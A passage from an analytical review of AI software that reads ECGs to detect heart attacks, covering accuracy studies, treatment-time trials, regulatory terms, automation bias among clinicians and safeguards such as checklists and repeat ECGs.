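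The 42% figure for clinicians is given without a count, but angiograms found 118 occlusions in 283 patients, or 41.7%. If the 42% comes from these numbers, it measures how often an angiogram found an occlusion, not what share of occlusions clinicians recognised on the ECG. Troponin results helped to decide who had an angiogram, and doctors also have good reasons to order one for patients whose arteries turn out not to be fully blocked. The clinicians' true sensitivity can't be calculated from these figures. The reference diagnoses came from the clinicians' own diagnostic pathway, so any occlusion it missed would be counted as absent.

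The result is encouraging even with the right labels. Among patients whom the STEMI criteria would have left in the slower queue, the AI picked out 91 with an occlusion and only 17 without one. But a negative answer lowered the chance of an occlusion from 7.9% to 2.0%, still about 1 in 50. Federico Nani, who presented the study, said the single-centre results needed further validation.

*AI enhanced electrocardiogram for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (2026) reports less favourable results in high-risk patients without ST elevation. Specificity was 78% and sensitivity was limited on the first ECG, but repeat ECGs improved detection.

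### Effects on treatment times and survival

Accuracy helps patients only if someone acts on the result in time. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found just 11 prospective clinical trials of AI-read ECGs for any purpose.

One of them, the ARISE trial in Taiwan, randomised 43,234 patients to test whether AI alerts for STEMI would speed up treatment. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the median door-to-balloon time in the emergency department was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without (P = 0.002). The difference was larger for the longest waits, with a quarter of patients waiting over 89.5 minutes with the alerts and over 137 minutes without.

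*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* notes that this comparison included only 77 patients with the alerts and 68 without. The researchers also didn't analyse everyone in the group they were randomised to, which may have favoured the AI.

The AI group also had fewer cardiac deaths (odds ratio 0.73, P = 0.029). Faster treatment alone probably doesn't explain a reduction that large. By the guideline's figure of 7.5% more relative risk for every 30 minutes of delay, treating patients 14 minutes sooner would lower the risk of death by only about 3.5%. The alerts may have helped in other ways, but with so few deaths the result could easily overstate the benefit.

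Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, studied ECG Buddy, a Korean program, at a hospital in Busan in 2024. Doctors saw the AI's reading on alternate days. Mean door-to-balloon time was 40 minutes on AI days and 47 minutes on the others. For patients with atypical symptoms, such as stomach pain or dizziness, the wait for the procedure was 42 minutes on AI days and 57 minutes on the others. Deaths in hospital were about 17% on both kinds of day.

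On days when doctors couldn't see the AI's reading, the researchers compared the two on 118 ECGs:

| | Doctors alone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| STEMIs missed, of 60 | 19 | 2 |
| False alarms, of 58 | 9 | 14 |

The published P values don't fit these counts. The gain in sensitivity should have a P value well below the paper's 0.027, while a difference of five false alarms could be due to chance. Patients on AI days had fewer other illnesses but more urgent triage grades, and either difference could have affected how quickly doctors treated them. The study is therefore weaker evidence than ARISE that AI speeds up treatment.

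The largest trial of Queen of Hearts is DIFOCCULT-3, with 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish centres. Its main outcome combines death from any cause and readmission to hospital within a year, according to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*. In a press release about its algorithm, PMcardio (2025) described treatment "up to five hours faster" and better short-term outcomes in the AI group. Both were secondary results, and five hours is the largest difference rather than the typical one. Recruitment was due to finish in October 2025, so the last patients would complete their year of follow-up in October 2026. No result for the main outcome appears to be public yet.

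DIFOCCULT-3 may not isolate the effect of the software either. *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (2026), an abstract from the trial, describes an approach that combines AI with clinical judgment, subtle ECG changes, blood tests and imaging. Any improvement in outcomes could come from teaching doctors to look for occlusions as well as from the AI.

### What the American authorisation covers

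Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no approved equivalent. The FDA's summary of the decision doesn't appear to be public yet, so the terms of use come from the company.

Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* limits the American version to patients aged 22 or over with symptoms of a possible acute coronary syndrome. It is intended for patients whose first ECG has already been judged low or indeterminate risk. A cardiology specialist should review the findings, and no one should base treatment on the output alone. A negative output doesn't rule out a STEMI or an occlusion, and clinicians should not change standard care because of it.

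If clinicians follow these terms, the software can add detections, but its failure to flag an ECG can't delay anyone's treatment. The clinician also reads the ECG first, which gives them a chance to form an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Both are sensible protections against errors of omission.

The terms may be hard to follow in practice. A negative result is informative, as the fall from 7.9% to 2.0% in Bolzano shows, so a busy physician with one free bed will be tempted to use it. The terms also don't describe what appears on the screen when the software detects nothing. A reassuring message such as "no heart attack detected" could have much the same effect as "normal ECG", while a blank screen might leave the physician unsure whether the analysis had run.

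The terms are also hard to reconcile with the company's advertising. In *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*, Powerful Medical promises fewer false calls to the angiography team, but preventing a false call requires someone to hold back because the AI was negative, which is a change in care. Staff had also already judged the registry's patients likely to have a STEMI, so they were not the low or indeterminate cases in the American terms. The reduction from 41.8% to 7.9% is therefore weak support for the way American hospitals are supposed to use the product.

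### When better software leaves more heart attacks undetected

Suppose old software misses 30 of 100 heart attacks and clinicians, who know its faults, catch 80% of those misses, leaving 6 undetected. New software misses only 8, but clinicians have stopped checking, so all 8 go undetected. To do as well as before, clinicians would have to catch 2 of the 8, or a quarter.

More generally, let *m* be the number of heart attacks that the software misses and *c* the share of those that clinicians catch. The two arrangements break even when:

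*c*(new) = 1 − *m*(old) × (1 − *c*(old)) / *m*(new)

The required share depends heavily on how good clinicians were at catching the old software's misses. In the Swedish study, the Glasgow program missed about 318 occlusions and Queen of Hearts missed 224:

| Share of the Glasgow program's misses that clinicians catch | Share of the AI's misses they must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 1% |
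| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% |

Almost any improvement in the software would help if clinicians rarely caught the old program's misses, but a modest improvement could do harm if they had caught most of those misses and then began checking less carefully.

The benefit also depends on which heart attacks the new software finds, and is greatest if it finds those that clinicians overlook. In the invented example, clinicians overlooked six even when checking carefully. If the new software misses the same six, clinicians can recognise only two of its eight misses. They would have to catch both just to match the old result, so the better software would bring no improvement.

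There is fairly good evidence that more accurate AI readers reduce the danger. In the developers' test, 218 patients had a delayed angiogram and an occlusion that didn't meet the STEMI criteria. The AI identified 133 of them (61%) on the first ECG. The European Society of Cardiology's *Can AI improve the detection of occlusion MIs from ECGs* describes another model, which flagged 47% of patients whose treatment had taken more than two hours.

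The heart attacks that a more accurate AI reader still misses are difficult to detect. Of the 224 occlusions that Queen of Hearts missed in Sweden, seven met the STEMI criteria. A clinician who carefully measured every ST segment but looked for nothing else would have caught those seven, or 3%. Finding the rest would have required noticing subtler signs, repeating the ECG, or paying attention to the patient's symptoms.

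Only three of the patients whose occlusions the AI missed had an angiogram within 90 minutes, although their clinicians never saw its output. The clinicians may have recognised more of these heart attacks, because a patient can be diagnosed and still not reach the laboratory in time. Even among patients the AI would have flagged, only 21 had an angiogram that quickly. Still, if clinicians promptly treat few of the patients the AI misses, even without seeing a reassuring reading, complacency can prevent fewer early diagnoses.

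### Whether accuracy breeds complacency

Goddard's evidence that people monitor a consistently reliable system less closely suggests that clinicians may check a more accurate tool less. But they can only respond to a difference in reliability if they notice it. In the Swedish data, about 1 in 75 tracings that the Glasgow program left unflagged came from a patient with an occlusion, compared with 1 in 107 for Queen of Hearts. Few physicians could detect that difference from experience, particularly as many never learn what happened to the patient.

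The difference in the flags is easier to notice. About a quarter of the Glasgow program's flags were correct, compared with half of the AI's. A physician who learns to trust the flags may also come to trust the absence of one, and advertising could encourage this. Better ECG software could plausibly increase complacency, but the ECG studies don't test for that effect.

None of the results above shows what share of an AI reader's misses clinicians catch when they can see its output. Choi could in principle have measured this by comparing, between the two kinds of alternating days, how often doctors recognised STEMIs that the AI had missed. But the AI missed only 2 of 60 STEMIs, and at that rate researchers would need about 3,000 to collect 100 misses. An experiment could instead use tracings that the AI is known to misread, although participants might then notice how often it was wrong.

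A trial can also count what the clinician and the software miss together, without separating their contributions. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, did this for breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists, then counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include those that the first reading missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without.

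If the AI made the radiologists less careful, this didn't outweigh its help. But emergency physicians often have no second reader. An equivalent ECG trial would have to follow patients after a negative reading, including those sent home, and count the heart attacks that were discovered later.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

In the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, experience reduced the harm from wrong AI suggestions but did not eliminate it. This suggests that hospitals can't rely on senior clinicians to catch everything the AI misses.

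In the invented example, the most and least experienced radiologists would fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. The very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If clinicians caught that share of the new software's eight misses, between four and five heart attacks would go undetected, compared with six with the old software. If they caught 19.8%, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, slightly more than six would go undetected. This is only an illustration, because mammograms aren't ECGs and the experiment's wrong suggestions included errors other than missed cancers. The suggestions were also wrong often enough to make a reader suspicious.

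In two smaller experiments, wrong advice had almost no effect on experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the results concern false flags, not missed findings.

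*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, comes closer to an error of omission because some patients had cancer and the AI's estimate was misleading. The misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of radiology residents early in their training. Advanced residents, who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging, were about as accurate with misleading estimates as when the AI was right.

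The advanced residents' protection may have come more from practice at that task than from years in medicine. An emergency physician with 20 years' experience has read thousands of ECGs, but may rarely have learned afterwards which "normal" ones came from patients with a blocked artery.

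## Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard against a missed ST elevation is to repeat the ECG while the patient still has symptoms. Researchers have also tested checklists on ECG readers several times, with mixed results. Most other measures that experts recommend, including covering the machine reading, are based on reasoning or research in other fields.

| Safeguard | Error it mainly addresses | Evidence from ECG readers |
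|---|---|---|
| Reading before uncovering the machine's text | Both | No known trial |
| Checklist | Omission | Several experiments with mixed results |
| Several suggested diagnoses | Commission | One experiment, with the right answer always listed |
| Showing uncertainty | Both | One planned experiment |
| Marking the leads behind a flag | Commission | Mostly clinicians' opinions |
| Rewording "normal" | Omission | No known trial |
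| Practice on wrong readings | Both | No known trial |
| Repeat ECGs | Omission | Registry data |
| Audit of unflagged heart attacks | Omission | Audits find cases, but their effect is unknown |
| Over-read requirement | Both | Many errors survive it |

### Reading the tracing before the printed diagnosis

If a physician covers the machine reading, neither a false flag nor a false "normal" can influence the first interpretation. EMOttawa, an emergency medicine teaching blog, recommends a method adapted from Ken Grauer, the expert who commented on McLaren's four patients. The physician covers the text and interprets the tracing in the usual way, then uses the machine's interval measurements to save time, and finally goes through its diagnostic statements one by one as a second opinion.

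EMOttawa cites no trial of this method. The closest evidence is Goddard's prescribing experiment, in which doctors sometimes abandoned a correct answer they had already given after seeing the computer's advice.

Reading the ECG before uncovering the computer's interpretation removes the machine's influence, but it doesn't improve the reader's skill or prevent the errors they would have made alone. A systematic review of 78 studies, summarised by EMOttawa, found that accuracy in reading ECGs was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows.

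The habit adds almost no time for physicians who already examine every tracing properly, but those who let the heading replace part of the reading lose the time that shortcut was saving them.

### What the checklist experiments found

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, asked 16 cardiology residents to interpret 12 difficult ECGs and then check their own answers. For half the ECGs, they told the residents only to check silently. For the other half, they listed six items to identify: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), ischaemia and intervals. They tracked the residents' eyes during the check.

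| Average per ECG | Checklist | Simple instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Checking time | 32 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Times the eye came to rest | 88 | 52 |
| Share of the 12 leads looked at | 65% | 55% |

The checklist removed roughly 18% of the residents' errors, which had averaged about 1.5 per ECG. Compared with the simple instruction, it corrected about one more error for every four ECGs and took 11 seconds longer per ECG. For the invented department's 10,000 triage ECGs, the extra time would total about 31 hours a year.

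The eye movements suggest that the checklist worked by making residents look at the tracing again, which a complacent reader fails to do. The residents could also take as much extra time as they wanted, which might explain the benefit by itself. Even with the checklist, they looked again at only about eight of the twelve leads, so a reader can consider "ischaemia" without rechecking every ST segment. A fixed check in which the reader records the height of the ST segment in each lead would be harder to complete without looking at them all, but no study appears to have tested one.

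Earlier experiments also favoured checklists. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists a 2013 experiment in which cardiology fellows averaged 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer studied 44 clinicians, from novice to expert, and found that novices benefited most (*Finding and fixing mistakes*).

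In a larger trial, neither of two checklists significantly reduced errors. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, randomly assigned 40 first-year residents and 21 senior cardiology trainees to three groups, and each participant read 20 ECGs. One group checked its answers with the same six items, another with questions about cognitive bias, and the third with only an instruction to check carefully. Participants changed only 97 of 1,220 interpretations, and the average number of errors in those 97 was almost the same before the change (1.87) and after it (1.86).

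Five of the ECGs in this trial came with a plausible but wrong suggestion in the patient's history, which resembles a false machine reading. One history mentioned a triage nurse's concern about atrial fibrillation. Another raised the possibility of recurrent pericarditis, but the ECG showed a STEMI in the front wall of the heart. On these five ECGs, first-year residents averaged 1.84 errors with the plain instruction and 1.34 with the six-item checklist. The checklist may have helped them, but the groups had only 11 and 15 residents, and senior trainees did slightly worse with it.

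The researchers suggest that the 2013 experiment found a benefit because its cases were harder, with almost three times as many errors in each. AHRQ's figure of 1.04 errors for the 2013 experiment doesn't easily fit this explanation, because it is slightly lower than the 2019 trial's average of 1.19. The two sources may have counted errors differently.

A checklist can also fail because the reader lacks the knowledge to use it. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* reports that a checklist didn't significantly improve primary care paediatricians' detection of abnormal ECGs, and warns that a list can draw attention away from features it omits. In a 1999 experiment cited by the 2019 trial, readers who worked through ECG features without a diagnosis in mind made more errors. Interpreting the tracing normally and then checking the ST segments therefore seems safer than replacing interpretation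 with a list.

Readers do not appear to have seen a machine reading in any of these experiments. The results provide some support for checking again, but they can't show that a checklist reduces the influence of a false "normal".

### A "normal" tracing with slight ST elevation

Suppose a 56-year-old woman has had chest pain for 40 minutes, and the software labels her ECG "normal". Her department requires physicians to read the tracing before uncovering the label. The measurements below are invented, and a minus sign means ST depression.

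| Lead | First ECG | Repeat after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| II | 0.6 mm | 1.3 mm |
| III | 0.9 mm | 2.0 mm |
| aVF | 0.8 mm | 1.7 mm |
| I | −0.3 mm | −0.7 mm |
| aVL | −0.6 mm | −1.4 mm |

No lead on the first ECG reaches the 1 mm threshold, so a program that applies the STEMI criteria flags nothing. With the label covered, the physician checks each group of leads and sees slight ST elevation in the lower-wall leads, II, III and aVF, and ST depression in aVL, which records the heart from nearly the opposite direction. This pattern can mean that an artery to the lower wall is closing. A faulty contact at the left leg electrode could also produce it, because all four leads use that electrode.

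The physician writes "slight inferior ST elevation, possible heart attack" and then uncovers the software's label. The rule should cover disagreements between the physician and the software, or the physician may defer to the software. In this department, staff check the electrodes and repeat the ECG within 15 minutes. The repeat meets the STEMI threshold in all three inferior leads, and the physician calls in the angiography team.

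If the physician had written "ST segments flat", the label would have matched a wrong interpretation and perhaps made the physician more confident in it. The rule would not have prompted another ECG, and the woman's continuing pain would have been the main reason to repeat it. The rule also leads to repeat recordings for healthy patients whose slight elevation turns out to be harmless.

### Changing what the reader sees

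A hospital could enforce the read-first habit by hiding the machine reading on screen until the physician enters an interpretation. To avoid delaying treatment, it might let STEMI flags appear immediately. But physicians would soon learn that a hidden reading means no flag, and the blank heading could reassure them much as "normal" does. The hospital could instead send flags to a second clinician while the first reads the ECG without seeing them, though this would interrupt the second clinician's work. No ECG trial appears to have compared these arrangements.

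**Listing several diagnoses** makes the reader choose instead of accepting one answer. Fellows in Brno did better with four suggestions than with a single wrong one, but the right diagnosis was always among the four. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment that isn't specific to ECGs, cites earlier evidence that doctors often miss diagnoses they never considered. A list could therefore help with a missed occlusion, but only if the program suggested occlusion even when it had detected nothing.

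Showing uncertainty could help with borderline results. A physician who saw that Queen of Hearts had scored the 62-year-old Swedish man's ECG 0.49, just under the cut-off, would have more reason to re-examine it than one who saw only a negative result. A rule-based program could print the highest ST segment and its lead. Physicians can also misread a score, because 0.49 means a 49% chance of an occlusion only if the developers have matched scores to how often occlusions actually occur. Bauer's planned experiment could show how readers respond to such estimates.

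Marking the leads a flag is based on lets the reader check them and more easily reject the flag if the marked segment is obviously noise. The clinicians interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues liked such marks, but one said that highlighting "automatically adds weight" to the software's conclusion. Another warned that drawing attention to one area means neglecting others. Marks could therefore make some false flags more convincing, and physicians in emergencies may have no time to study them.

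Explaining a flag doesn't help when the software misses a finding, because the program can mark only leads in which it has detected something. If it labels the woman's first ECG "normal", leads II, III and aVF carry no marks. Readers who get used to marks may also look less carefully at unmarked leads. Printing the ST height for every lead would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a flag, though the measurements could be wrong.

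"No STEMI criteria detected" describes a negative result more accurately than "normal" and takes no longer to read, but a hurried physician could take it to mean "no heart attack". Adding "does not exclude a blocked artery" would be clearer, although people may stop noticing a warning that appears on almost every tracing. Hospitals could test the wording cheaply by randomly assigning headings to stored ECGs, including some with missed ST elevation.

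### Practice on the software's mistakes

General teaching about bias has little evidence behind it. Everyone in the 2019 checklist trial watched a presentation on diagnostic error, and one group also learned to recognise particular biases. That group did no better on the ECGs designed to induce those biases. Sibbald and colleagues conclude that educators might spend less time on such methods until there is evidence of a larger effect.

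Bittencourt recommends training specific to each tool, so that users can recognise when it is likely to perform badly. For ECG software, trainees could practise on ECGs it has misread, with the patient's angiogram as feedback. These should include heart attacks labelled "normal" as well as false STEMI flags. Trainees who saw only false flags might learn to reject flags but still trust "normal", while those who saw only missed heart attacks might begin to see ST elevation where there is none.

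The exercise couldn't use a realistic error rate, because occlusions are so rare among "normal" tracings that a trainee could practise for months without seeing one. Trainers would need to include many more and tell trainees this, or trainees could end up distrusting the software too much.

The evidence for this kind of training comes from other fields, and Goddard is more optimistic about it than Parasuraman and Manzey. Better general ECG skills should at least reduce the reading errors that the machine did not influence. In the editorial *From Tracings to Thinking*, Solano (2026) calls for protected teaching time, feedback and error analysis, and cites a British study in which paediatricians' accuracy rose from 61.5% to 73.3% after they used a structured educational resource.

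### Repeat ECGs, audits and feedback

A repeat ECG gives staff another chance to recognise a heart attack, whatever caused the first miss. In the American registry that Rao and colleagues cite, most patients whose first ECG didn't show their STEMI soon had one that did. A standing order to repeat the ECG at set intervals while pain lasts would be safer than leaving the decision to a physician reassured by the first label. Each repeat takes up a technician's time, and someone still has to read the new tracing because the software may label that one "normal" too.

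Naming the physician responsible for each ECG keeps tracings from going unread when everyone assumes a colleague has seen them. There is little evidence of a benefit. At the hospital Mawri and colleagues studied, making emergency physicians the first readers sped up the call to the angiography team by only three minutes. The main drawback is more interruptions, which is why some researchers would postpone review of "normal" tracings.

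An audit of heart attacks the computer didn't flag would extend McLaren and colleagues' review of Code STEMI patients to everyone with a blocked artery, including those first treated as non-STEMI. Readers who don't know the outcomes would need to reread the tracings, mixed with ECGs from patients without a heart attack, because a slight elevation is easier to see once the angiogram is known. If they recognise the heart attack, the original physician may have looked too briefly or been swayed by the computer's label. Otherwise, more careful reading would probably not have helped.

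Reviewing 60 patients a year for 15 minutes each would take 15 hours. No study cited here shows that such audits reduce misses, but a hospital can use them to measure how often its software labels an occlusion "normal".

Bittencourt also wants developers to work with users and learn how their tools perform in practice. Only the manufacturer can change a proprietary program, so it needs to hear about the program's failures. A useful report would include the digital tracing, the software version and the final diagnosis. Hospitals should report false alarms as well as missed heart attacks, because a manufacturer that hears only about misses could lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

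### Whether an over-read requirement works when the reader is complacent

Professional guidance, including the American guideline's ten-minute rule, already calls for a clinician to read the ECG. EMOttawa says that a computer reading of "normal" doesn't replace a physician's close scrutiny. *The computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2019) suggests combining human and computer analysis.

A rule that relies on a physician to over-read the tracing is weakest when the physician trusts the software too much. Suppose the software fails to flag 20 of 100 STEMIs, and physicians recognise 70% of those when they examine the ST segment. If they examine the ST segment on all 20 tracings, 6 STEMIs go undetected. If they examine it on only half, 13 go undetected. All 20 tracings could carry a physician's signature in both cases, so counting signatures would not reveal the difference.

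The atrial fibrillation studies suggest that this weakness matters in practice, because physicians left many of the computer's false diagnoses uncorrected. Some physicians may have checked carefully and still been wrong, but either way the requirement did not protect the misdiagnosed patients.

A second over-reader who sees both the machine's label and a colleague's agreement with it helps less than expected. A requirement to read the tracing independently would be easier to verify if physicians had to record the ST height in each group of leads before seeing the label. A complacent physician could still enter zeros, but an auditor could compare the entries with the tracing.

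### European and American rules on over-reliance

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of it, understand the system's limits and override its output. The article doesn't specify how results should be displayed or set a maximum number of missed heart attacks. The 2019 checklist trial gives some reason to doubt that awareness alone will change how people read ECGs.

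According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices are high-risk under the Act because an outside body must assess them. The high-risk requirements for these devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that amendments moved the date to 2 August 2028, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 could limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. Conventional ECG programs may already fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

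The US FDA discusses automation bias in its guidance on clinical decision support software, including errors of both commission and omission. It says the bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, citing a single conference paper from 2004.

The guidance is non-binding and mainly explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the January 2026 revision clarifies the four legal criteria for that exemption. Software that analyses an ECG waveform doesn't qualify, so the guidance's passage on automation bias doesn't cover how manufacturers should word or display an ECG reading. The authorisation of an individual product can set specific limits, as it did for Queen of Hearts.

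The FDA's 2022 guidance associated automation bias with software that gives one specific output instead of a list of options, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt.

The exemption could also allow an error of commission to spread. Under the guidance, an ECG report annotated by a clinician, for example with "atrial fibrillation", is medical information that exempt software may use. If the clinician copied a false machine diagnosis into that report, a program that recommends treatments would receive the diagnosis as a clinician's finding.
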